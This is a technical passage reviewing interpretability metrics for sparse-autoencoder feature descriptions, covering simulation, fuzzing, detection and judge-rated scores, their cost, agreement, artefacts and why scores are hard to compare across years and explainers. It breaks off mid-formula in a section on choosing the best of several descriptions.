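Fuzzing and detection cost less than a fifth as much as the cheaper version of simulation. If a closed model doesn't provide the probabilities of the tokens in its prompt, simulation has to run token by token, which costs roughly 30 times as much as fuzzing or more. Embedding scoring is cheaper than fuzzing and detection, at about 50 dollars for 100,000 features.

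The estimates don't account for caching, which lets a provider charge less for text repeated from one prompt to the next. Most of the input in every row is repeated text. Counting only the remaining input tokens, all-at-once simulation needs about three times as many as fuzzing, instead of five.

Simulation, however, gains more from an expensive scorer. Fuzzing and detection scores were similar with Llama and Claude as scorers, so Paulo and colleagues suggest that the fair comparison is between fuzzing with Llama and simulation with Claude, which costs nearly 50 times as much.

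### How far the scores agree

A score that takes less compute could replace simulation if it ranked descriptions in the same order. Paulo and colleagues computed all the text-based scores for 800 descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features and compared the scores by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. They also had people grade 81 descriptions against about 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens).

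| Score | Correlation with simulation (800 descriptions) | Correlation with human grades (81 descriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both depend on which tokens are active. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend on whether the whole passage fits the explanation, and they agree better with each other. The correlation between embedding and surprisal is 0.79, and between detection and embedding it is 0.71. Detection also has a correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing, so it lies somewhere between the two groups.

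Fuzzing does best against the human grades, but not by much. With 81 descriptions, the 95% interval around fuzzing's 0.69 is roughly 0.56 to 0.79, which includes the values for simulation and detection. The grading scale may also favour token-level scores, because its top grade goes to descriptions that account for the active tokens. None of its four grades penalises a description for also fitting text where the feature is inactive.

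One feature that Paulo and colleagues examined, from layer 8 of Gemma, shows why fuzzing and simulation scores can disagree. The explainer described it as URLs containing query parameters, the part of a web address that requests specific data. This description scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer had to tell marked pieces of web addresses from marked pieces of other text, which is easy. In simulation, it had to predict which tokens within the address activate the feature, and the description doesn't specify them.

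The approximation √(precision × recall) from the discussion of simulation scoring shows how large the penalty can be. In a hypothetical example, a simulator predicts activity on all 28 tokens of a long address, but the feature is active on only one. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/28, so the score is about 0.19. A description can therefore identify the right text almost perfectly and still get a very low correlation.

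The other feature activates on verbs such as "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". It was described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. In fuzzing, the scorer saw "is" in brackets, recognised a linking verb and answered correctly. In detection, it had to judge whole passages without brackets, and most English passages contain a linking verb. The only other clue was the tone, which seems to have misled the scorer. It rejected the passage about syntax and accepted a sentence about a neuroscientist who "calls the research a technologic tour de force".

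Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree without either being wrong. An explanation of the linking-verb feature can score high on fuzzing because it identifies the right tokens, and low on detection because it doesn't identify the contexts in which the feature activates. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting more than one score.

Scores can't be compared across years if the metric changes partway through the series. If a research group had used simulation until 2024 and fuzzing afterwards, the URL feature's score would appear to jump from 0.19 to 0.97, even though its description hadn't changed. Rescaling one metric to match the other's average wouldn't make the scores comparable, because the metrics rank descriptions differently. A change from simulation to detection would be worse, since the two rankings share only about a fifth of their variance (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

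### Easy and hard negatives

Detection and fuzzing were meant to test precision as well as recall. Like top-and-random scoring, however, they reveal that a description is too broad only if their negatives (passages where the feature is inactive) include text that the description wrongly covers. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text Paulo and colleagues collected, and a random passage is almost always unrelated to the description.

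For the earlier feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the over-broad description "the word 'stop'" covers every activating passage. If one random passage in 200 contains "stop", this description also wrongly covers an average of 0.5 out of 100 random negatives, so its expected balanced accuracy is above 0.99. The too-narrow description "'stop' after 'don't'" covers half of the activating passages and gets 0.75. If every negative contained "stop" in some other context, the broad description would drop to 0.5, because a scorer using it would answer yes to every passage, while the narrow one would stay at 0.75.

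As with simulation, the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs tend to split a general feature into several rarer, more specific ones. Gemma's 131,000-feature SAE had a median detection score of 0.74, against 0.70 for the 16,000-feature one. The larger SAE's features may be easier to describe, but random negatives would produce a gap in the same direction even if the features were no easier to describe.

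Hard negatives are non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. EleutherAI proposed taking them from passages that activate a neighbouring feature, meaning one with a similar decoder direction in the SAE. Its delphi library, the public code for these scores, can also search for non-activating passages that are close in meaning to the activating ones. Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that many descriptions fail to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this problem visible by reporting separate AUROCs for random negatives and for passages that activate a neighbouring feature.

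Drawing negatives from neighbouring features also makes scores hard to compare over time. A feature's nearest neighbour is probably closer in a larger dictionary, so the test gets harder as the SAE grows, while a test with random negatives gets easier. Either way, a change in the score reflects both the quality of the descriptions and the difficulty of the passages.

Negatives can also be easy to identify because of how the pipeline builds them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the feature activated most strongly on the middle token, which was therefore marked. The negatives almost never had a mark there. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced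 accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored these runs.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. If the negatives' marks were at uniformly random positions instead, the same rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the language models. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969. The models don't seem to have used the pattern. When the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it, though there were only 16 such passages for each scorer.

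Chen also proves a limit on how well any rule that reads only the marks can do:

best balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)

D measures how much the patterns of marks differ between activating and silent passages. It is 0 if the two distributions of patterns are the same and 1 if they have no patterns in common. The right null baseline for a scorer that ignores the description is 0.5 only when D is 0. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the score of the best rule that doesn't use the description. Random descriptions scored 0.51 in Paulo and colleagues' tests, which suggests that Llama didn't use the patterns of marks as cues in those tests, but a different scorer might.

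### SAEBench's score

Many later papers use a variant of detection from a benchmark instead of the original form. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated over 200 SAEs on eight measures, including one they call automated interpretability, which later papers often report as "AutoInterp". Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in detail in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*

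For each feature, the pipeline cuts 21-token windows from ordinary text. The explainer writes a description from 15 windows, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with probability proportional to their activation. The judge, GPT-4o mini in SAEBench, receives the description and 14 other, unmarked windows. Two of these have very high activations, two come from the proportional sampling, and ten are random. The judge lists the windows it predicts will activate the feature, or answers "None". A window counts as active if any token in it exceeds 1% of the feature's highest recorded activation. The feature's score is the fraction of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly.

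The choice of plain accuracy matters because the test is unbalanced. If none of the ten random windows activates the feature, a judge that always answers "None" scores 10/14, or 0.71. A judge that finds the two strongest windows and misses the other two scores 12/14, or 0.86, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.75. An AutoInterp score of 0.86 may therefore reflect the same performance as a detection score of 0.75 on Paulo and colleagues' balanced test. The test windows also lean towards strong activations, where descriptions do best.

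SAEBench's score has the same weakness as SAEs grow, because its only negatives are random windows. Karvonen and colleagues found that the score generally rose with dictionary size, between 4,000 and 65,000 features, for every SAE design they tried. They took this to mean that larger dictionaries have more interpretable features, which may be true, but the score could also have risen because the negatives became easier. They also note that automated interpretability scores have often not differed significantly between SAE designs.

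Scores with this name vary in other ways too. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as the judge's average precision, but the formula they give is accuracy. They compute it for 1,000 features per SAE but average over a random 100. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, reports AutoInterp scores with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Three people also repeated the explaining and judging for 30 features. They agreed with GPT-5 mini on 97.3% of the individual predictions, but the correlation between their scores and the model's was only 0.74. Presumably most of the windows were easy, so the people and the model could agree on nearly all of them and still differ on the few that made some features score higher than others.

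## Interpretability ratings given by a language-model judge

In simulation, detection and fuzzing, the scorer makes predictions, and the feature's real activations show which of them are right. A judged rating has no such check. A language model, called the judge, reads a description next to some text and picks a grade for the fit from a written scale, or rubric. In the simplest version, the average grade is the score:

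S = average over features u and passages x of G( d(u), x )

Here d(u) is the description and G is the judge. The formula no longer includes the metric m, which compared the scorer's output with the true activations. The activations now only determine which passages the judge sees. If a new judge gives higher ratings under the same rubric, the score rises, and the procedure doesn't show why.

### Anthropic's two rubrics

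The earlier of the two rubrics was for a person. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The researchers, at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. One of them therefore graded a sample of features and neurons blind. For each one, he formed an interpretation from the text that activated it and from the tokens whose probability it raised. He then gave points:

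| What the annotator graded | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the strongly activating tokens | 0–5 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the tokens made more probable | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks on the row for tokens made more probable has no misfits and so can't earn the extra point. A unit with a few misfits can also reach 14 by scoring 2 on that row and earning the extra point, so the total doesn't distinguish it from a unit whose tokens all fit.

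The annotator graded each band of activation strength separately, since many polysemantic neurons look interpretable if one reads only their strongest examples. He graded 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neurons, so for a typical neuron he couldn't form a hypothesis. The researchers "very subjectively" considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. In the same study, Claude 2 predicted activations, as in simulation scoring.

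A Claude model became the judge the following year. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For concrete features, such as one for Arabic script, the earlier study could compute how likely a stretch of text was under the concept. No such formula exists for "neuroscience". The researchers had also found that newer models could rate text against an interpretation more accurately. They asked Claude 3 Opus to grade passages, with the active text highlighted, on a four-point scale:

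- **3:** the feature "cleanly identifies the activating text".
- **2:** the feature has only a loose connection to the highlighted text, or it fits the words around that text.
- **1:** the feature is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
- **0:** the feature is "completely irrelevant throughout the context", relative to ordinary internet text.

Templeton and colleagues call the result specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature is active. This is recall in the terms used earlier for simulation. They graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features chosen for their simple interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for transit infrastructure. They also found that random features were significantly more specific than random neurons from the preceding layer.

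### Concept labels and Purity in FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines grades with activations. Its judge, GPT-4o mini by default, labels passages without being told where the feature is active. The label is 0 if the concept "is not expressed", 1 if it is "vaguely or partially expressed", and 2 if it is "clearly and unambiguously present". For each feature, the judge labels 500 passages, 15 at a time. Fifty come from the strongest activations and 450 from lower parts of the range, including passages where the feature may be inactive.

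Puri and colleagues then discard every passage labelled 1. The 2s become concept passages and the 0s non-concept passages, and they compute two scores from the same labels. Responsiveness measures whether concept passages activate the feature more strongly than the others:

Responsiveness = | 2 × AUROC − 1 |

The formula rescales AUROC to put chance at 0 instead of 0.5, so a Responsiveness of 0.78 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a unit whose activation falls in response to a concept scores as well as one whose activation rises.

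Purity measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It is the average precision of the passages when ranked from strongest to weakest activation. For each passage that expresses the concept, one computes the share of passages at or above it in the ranking that express the concept, and then averages these shares. If the concept passages rank first, second and fourth, Purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92.

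FADE has two more scores. For Clarity, the evaluating model writes passages that fit the description, and the score shows whether they activate the feature more than ordinary text does. For Faithfulness, the evaluating model is again a judge, and labels what the subject model writes when researchers change the feature's activation.

A description can score high on simulation and low on Purity. Puri and colleagues took the descriptions that Choi and colleagues wrote for Llama 3.1 8B neurons and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores to the average. The top 10% were only marginally better on Clarity and Responsiveness, and they were worse on Purity. If a neuron responds strongly to the described concept and to several unrelated ones, its description can still do well on simulation, but the unrelated passages near the top of the ranking lower its Purity.

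Purity also differs from detection in that it falls as dictionaries grow, while detection scores rise, so the two metrics would lead to opposite conclusions about whether larger SAEs are more interpretable. On Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of the model that Paulo and colleagues studied, Purity fell from 0.60 for an SAE with 16,000 features to 0.56 for one with 65,000, using Neuronpedia's descriptions. With Puri and colleagues' own descriptions, it fell from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suspect that finer features are harder to put into words.

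### Ten passages and two judges

Suppose two judges use Templeton and colleagues' scale to grade the same ten activating passages for a feature described as "the Golden Gate Bridge". The passages and grades are invented, but each judge could justify all of their grades using the rubric.

| Passage, by its highlighted text | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four passages that name the bridge | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
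| "the span" in a San Francisco travel guide | 2 | 3 |
| The fort beneath the bridge | 2 | 3 |
| Alcatraz | 1 | 2 |
| The Bay Bridge | 1 | 2 |
| The Eiffel Tower | 0 | 1 |
| A soup recipe | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **1.8** | **2.3** |

The mean is half a grade higher with the lenient judge, even though the feature, its description and the passages are the same. If a research group had used the strict judge in 2024 and the lenient one in 2026, it would have reported an improvement that came only from the change of judge.

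A common check on judges, the correlation between their ratings, would not catch this. The two columns have a correlation of 0.90, and the judges never rank two passages in opposite orders. Correlation ignores a shift in level, which is useful when ranking features within a single year but a serious problem when comparing years.

Subtracting half a grade from the lenient judge's scores wouldn't solve the problem either, because the size of the shift depends on how many borderline passages a feature has. The lenient judge adds a full grade to the five borderline passages and nothing to the rest. For a feature whose passages all name the bridge, both judges would give a mean of 3.0, and the correction would wrongly lower the lenient judge's mean to 2.5.

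Leniency has a less predictable effect on Purity, which can rise or fall depending on where in the activation range the judge is more generous. In the ranking above, the concept passages are first, second and fourth out of ten, and Purity is 0.92. If a more lenient judge changes only the third passage's label, from 0 to 1, that passage drops out of the calculation and Purity rises to 1. If the judge instead changes only the ninth passage's label, from 0 to 2, a passage that barely activates the feature now counts as containing the concept, and Purity falls to 0.80.

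### Ratings as a yearly measure

A short rating scale can't show further improvement once ratings reach the top. Claude 3 Opus judged all of the strong activations of Templeton and colleagues' four features to be highly consistent with their descriptions. Those features were hand-picked, but for any feature like them, a better description or a cleaner SAE could not raise the grade on strong activations. The 14-point rubric has more levels, but the median feature band was still only 2 points from the top in 2023. The typical neuron scored 0 on that rubric, and would still score 0 if it became slightly easier to interpret, but not enough for the annotator to form a hypothesis.

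Specificity falls with activation strength, so ratings of weaker activations leave more room below the top of the scale. But weaker activations supply most of the borderline passages, on which judges differ. The mean rating also depends on the share of weak activations in the sample. If 90% of a feature's activations are weak and rated 1, and the rest are strong and rated 3, a random sample averages 1.2, while a sample with equal numbers of weak and strong activations averages 2.0.

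*Scaling Monosemanticity* plots the grades against activation strength, so it doesn't have to choose one mix. People disagree about which part of the plot matters. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the bridge feature is active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* answers the general worry by noting that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Both points can be true, but a single average has to give more weight to one of them.

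The rubrics themselves also changed from one study to the next:

| | Grader | What the grader sees | Top grade | Middle grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One researcher | Activating text in bands, and the tokens made more probable | 14 points | Count towards the total |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Activating passages with highlights | 3 | Reported as grades |
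| Puri and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o mini | Passages without highlights, some of them silent | 2 | Discarded |

Rescaling can't convert one of these grades into another. For example, the feature might be active in a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, but only on the word "ferry", several sentences after the bridge is mentioned. Under the 2024 rubric, the passage would probably get a 1, because the wrong text is highlighted. Under the 2025 rubric it would get a 2, the top grade, because the concept is clearly present and the judge isn't shown the highlight.

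The wording of the prompt also affects severity. Puri and colleagues tell their judge to "use conservative ratings" and to choose the lower grade when uncertain. Without these instructions, the judge would presumably give more 1s and 2s. Severity in turn affects how much text the judge reads, because the pipeline draws another 500 passages if the first 500 contain fewer than 15 concept passages.

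It is easier to keep the rubric fixed than the judge. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features with structured patterns instead of plain English, copies the 0–2 scale and the rule for discarding 1s. Van der Ben and colleagues also copied Purity, but used Gemini Flash as the judge. They didn't try another judge, so any effect of the choice of judge would be in addition to the large effect they found from redrawing the passages. Their checklist for making papers comparable includes the explainer's name and version but omits the scorer.

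### How far judges agree

Puri and colleagues measured how often other models give the same label as GPT-4o, using Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma 2 2B features. GPT-4o labelled 287,715 passages. For each label, the table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's uses of it that another model matched.

| Judge | GPT-4o gave 0 (243,233 passages) | GPT-4o gave 1 (24,766) | GPT-4o gave 2 (19,716) |
|---|---|---|---|
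| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |

Puri and colleagues conclude that larger models give better evaluations, and that Llama 3.3 70B is comparable to GPT-4o mini. Weighting each column by its number of passages, GPT-4o mini matches GPT-4o on about 88% of passages, and Llama 3.3 70B matches it on about 84%. Some of this agreement means little, because a judge that ignored the text and always answered 0 would match GPT-4o on 84.5%.

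The two best judges also seem to differ in severity. GPT-4o mini disagrees with a fifth of GPT-4o's 2s but agrees with nearly all of its 0s, as a strict judge would. Llama 3.3 70B agrees with nearly all of the 2s but disagrees with 11.3% of the 0s, or about 27,000 passages, which is more than the total number GPT-4o labelled 2. Some of these disagreements may be replies in the wrong format, and the figures don't show how many of the 0s became 1s and how many became 2s. But a pipeline that switched from one of these judges to the other would probably get a different set of concept passages, even though the two models look interchangeable on average.

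Agreement is worst on the label 1, where even GPT-4o mini matches less than half the time. Discarding the 1s is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. If one judge gives a passage a 1 and another gives it a 0, only the second judge's Purity includes the passage.

GPT-4o is the reference in this comparison because it did best on general benchmarks. No person graded these passages, so the percentages measure closeness to GPT-4o, and a later model that read passages better than GPT-4o would lose points for every label it corrected. There is less evidence from people. Templeton and colleagues checked some of Claude's grades by hand and found them generally sound. In *C²R*, people repeated GPT-5 mini's work on 30 features, but they were making predictions about windows of text, not grading on a scale.

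Of these tests, the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini comes closest to measuring drift between versions of one judge, but it compares a large model with a small one of the same generation. Puri and colleagues pinned GPT-4o mini to its July 2024 version, so another group could rerun their judge for as long as OpenAI offers that version. After that, no one can directly measure how severely the judge rated when it produced their published Purity scores.

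Purity's null baseline is uncertain too. If activations had nothing to do with the description, the average precision would be roughly the share of concept passages among those kept. With GPT-4o's labels that share is 7.5% overall, but it varies by feature and rises with a judge that gives more 2s. Weak descriptions score far above this level. When Puri and colleagues described each feature only by the ten words whose probability it raises most, without looking at any text that activates it, the average Purity was 0.61, against 0.60 for Neuronpedia's descriptions and 0.69 for their own. Those ten words often hint at the right topic, so they aren't a true null, but the best of the other descriptions scored only 0.08 higher.

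### What ratings can credit

Despite these problems, a judge can recognise a correct description that a simulator can't use. Templeton and colleagues found a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that activates on mistakes in code, including a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. To predict its activations from the description "errors in code", a simulator has to find the bug and guess which tokens around it are active. A judge that sees the highlighted passage only has to recognise that the code there is wrong. If the simulator can't find the bug, the description gets a low score even though it may be correct.

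A rubric can also include evidence that activation prediction leaves out. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. The median feature of the shuffled model scored higher on activation prediction than the median feature of the real one, because many of the shuffled model's features respond to a single token and are trivial to predict. Human graders scored the real model's features higher. Their rubric gives up to 3 of its 14 points for whether a feature raises the probability of sensible tokens. Features in the shuffled model don't, so even the cleanest can get at most 11.

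Because the judge gives credit for related meaning, it can also miss that a description is too broad. One feature in *FADE* responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described simply as "belt". Responsiveness and Purity were both high, since passages with the expression do mention a belt. Clarity was low, because new passages about belts didn't activate the feature. A specificity grade would have missed the error too, because the judge sees only passages where the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had more difficulty measuring the reverse, how reliably a feature responds to text that fits its description. For the bridge feature, they made only a basic check, finding that it activated strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

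## When the explainer improves

Suppose a research group has Llama 3.1 8B describe an SAE's features, and two years later has a stronger model describe the same features. With the same scorer and test passages, the median score is 0.05 higher. Should that increase count as inflation?

For someone who looks up a feature on Neuronpedia it is progress, because the new description predicts more accurately what the feature responds to.

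A rise in scores caused by a better explainer is inflation if the group also switched to a new SAE design and credits the design for the rise. The group can check by having the new explainer describe the old SAE's features too. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions with Llama 3.1 70B costs 200 dollars per million features. Scoring costs more, but a few hundred features are enough to estimate the median score.

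### How much a better explainer can add

Keep the scorer and the test passages fixed, and let S*(u) be the highest score that any description of unit u could reach. The description that explainer E writes falls short of this by

gap(u, E) = S*(u) − S(u, E)

If the average score rises between two years, either S* has risen or the gap has shrunk. A better explainer can shrink the gap but can't raise S*, so if it caused the rise, the old score was too low.

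The gap can't fall below zero, so better explainers can raise the score of a given set of features by at most the size of the gap. The saturation argument depends on this limit. If descriptions stop improving beyond a certain explainer, the gap must be nearly closed, and any later rise in the score of the same features has another cause.

Using the same explainer for two SAEs doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a better explainer might raise one SAE's score more than the other's. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer passages of 32 tokens and expected it to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. Longer passages would have required fewer examples or a stronger, more expensive explainer. An SAE with many such features would therefore score lower in their pipeline, even if a better explainer could describe them well. Two explainers could also have the same average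 score but rank the features differently. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini the same passages.

No one can compute S*, since that would mean trying every possible description. The score of any human description is a lower bound on S*, so if a person's description scores 0.06 higher than a model's, the model's gap is at least 0.06.

### Larger explainers and human writers

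Bills and colleagues varied the size of the explainer and paid contractors to write descriptions. The average score rose slowly with the size of the explainer, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Even GPT-4 did worse than people, averaging 0.15 to their 0.18, according to slides from a lecture at National Taiwan University, *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI").

The human average is low too. An explainer that matched the contractors would have added about 0.03, so most of the gap to a perfect score came from the neurons, the simulator or the limits of a short description.

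The slides also show two neurons that GPT-4 described badly. It said the first responds to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", but the human explanation was that it responds just after a typo. It described the second in terms of numbers, ordinals and possessives, but the human explanation was that it responds when a pattern has been broken. In both cases GPT-4 seems to have summarised the words on which the neuron was active, which have little in common because the trigger is the text before them.

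Paulo and colleagues made the same comparison for features of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the median scores.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

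They concluded that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to saturate, because Claude and Llama 70B scored so similarly. Human descriptions scored no better on fuzzing and detection. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that the gap had closed by 2024 and that a stronger explainer would add almost nothing.

The simulation scores don't fit this conclusion. Replacing Llama 8B with Claude as the explainer adds 0.04, and replacing Claude with a person adds another 0.06. About three quarters of the human descriptions scored at least 0.32, compared with about a quarter of Claude's. The simulation scores and the human descriptions each cover only 100 features, so the size of the human lead is uncertain. But people also led on simulation in the GPT-2 XL study, which used different neurons, a different explainer and a different simulator.

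A score can stop rising because the descriptions can't get better or because the test can't detect improvements. Fuzzing probably has the second problem, because when the negative examples are easy, a description that names roughly the right tokens already scores close to the maximum. A more exact description still raises the simulation score.

### Prompts that suit one model

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's descriptions might have been better if they had tuned the prompt for Claude. The prompt also asked for concise descriptions, which limits how much a stronger model can use its extra ability. Other settings had little effect with Llama 70B. Showing it 40 passages instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and showing 60 did not raise it further. Asking it to reason step by step made no difference to fuzzing scores. But a stronger explainer might make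 better use of more passages or more reasoning, so these results may not carry over to later models.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the prompt can distort a comparison between explainers. They compared the original layout, which puts one token and its activation on each line, with a layout called Summary, which gives the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. Summary prompts were less than half as long.

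| Measure | Layout | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation score, random neurons | Original | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| | Summary | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | Original | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| | Summary | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Similarity to the known answer, neuron puzzles | Original | 0.842 | 0.856 |
| | Summary | 0.850 | 0.866 |

GPT-4 has a clear lead over GPT-3.5 on simulation with the original prompt layout, but not with the shorter Summary layout. Anyone who compared the models using only the original layout would have credited GPT-4 with an improvement that the shorter prompt also gave GPT-3.5. The samples differed, since Lee and colleagues scored 960 random neurons with GPT-3.5 and 480 with GPT-4, but the standard errors are about 0.005 or less.

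The last two rows cover neuron puzzles, 19 artificial activation patterns that Bills and colleagues designed to have known correct descriptions. GPT-4's descriptions were closer to the correct ones with either layout. Nineteen puzzles are too few to be sure, but it looks as though GPT-4 was still the better explainer and the simulation score, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, did not reflect this.

### Explainers from 2025 and 2026

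The explainers in these comparisons read a fixed set of passages and answered once, but newer ones can run experiments. The idea goes back to the GPT-2 XL study, in which OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. In an example from the lecture slides, the first description of a neuron is "all". The neuron does not respond strongly to other sentences containing "all", so the revised description is "not all".

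Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, turned this into a longer procedure with GPT-5. GPT-5 proposes four explanations of a feature from the ten passages that activate it most strongly. It writes a test sentence for each explanation, the subject model processes the sentence, and GPT-5 uses the resulting activation to accept, reject or refine the explanation. The baseline, Neuronpedia's one-pass method, also used GPT-5 as the explainer.

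The evaluation covered 120 features, ten in each of four layers of three subject models. Generative accuracy, which measures whether new text written from the description activates the feature, rose from 0.30 to 0.59 when averaged over the twelve layers. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well the description predicts activations on held-out text, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. One feature of Qwen3-4b had the one-pass description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

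GPT-5's single-attempt explanations were clearly not the best it could produce, but it is harder to say how far the procedure closed the gap. The agent keeps explanations whose test sentences activate the feature, and generative accuracy measures almost exactly that, so some of the large gain in generative accuracy comes from selecting explanations by nearly the same test used to score them. The smaller gain in predictive accuracy is better evidence that the descriptions improved.

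The agent also had more data than the baseline, because it saw activations on its own sentences. To test whether choosing its own experiments helps the agent, researchers would need to give a one-pass model experimental results too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes such a control, in which Claude Opus 4.1 receives the output of every available tool on ten preselected prompts and writes its description in a single pass.

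In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions that newer models wrote without any experiments. They took Neuronpedia's descriptions by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for features in two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, and also trained their own explainer, SAEExplainer. The table averages their results over the six layers. The input score measures how accurately a description captures the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well it reflects the feature's effect on the model's output.

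| Source of the descriptions | Generative accuracy (%) | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 do much better than GPT-4o mini on the first two scores and about as well as each other. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores show a similar pattern, with Llama 8B behind and the two stronger models level. But here a trained explainer beat both of the strong models, so their similar scores didn't mean that no explainer could do better.

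Some of the difference between the models may come from their prompts. *DECODE* (2026) reports that the Neuronpedia descriptions it uses, by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came from different input configurations. If that is also true of the Claude and GPT-5 descriptions, the table mixes the effects of model and prompt, as in the GPT-3.5 comparison. GPT-4o mini is also a small model, so the gap between it and GPT-5 reflects size as well as a year of progress.

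*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on autonomous SAE research, reports a similar pattern among the latest models. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 65.0 and 65.8 overall, less than one standard deviation apart, while the expert reference scored 85.6. The benchmark covers more than describing features, so the 20-point difference isn't an estimate of the explainer gap, but it does show that models of one generation can plateau well below expert performance.

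The evidence supports saturation only for fuzzing and detection, among explainers up to 2024. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies tested newer explainers on Paulo and colleagues' features with the same scorer, which would show whether the plateau has held. The gap was at least 0.06 on simulation in 2024, and it was still large on generative accuracy for one-pass GPT-5. In principle, better explainers can inflate scores only up to a limit, but nobody has measured that limit.

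### Choosing the best of several descriptions

A research group can raise its scores without a better model by writing several descriptions of each unit and keeping the one that scores highest. Choi and colleagues did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the average score of the best description rose quickly with the first few candidates, then more slowly. A power law fitted to results for up to 25 candidates also predicted the results for up to 50.

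Part of the gain from selection is real, because some candidates are better than others. The rest is luck, because a candidate can happen to suit the passages used for choosing. Suppose the true quality of the candidates varies with standard deviation t, and luck adds variation with standard deviation n. If both follow a normal distribution, the best of k candidates beats the average candidate by

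measured gain ≈ c(k) × √(t² + n²)

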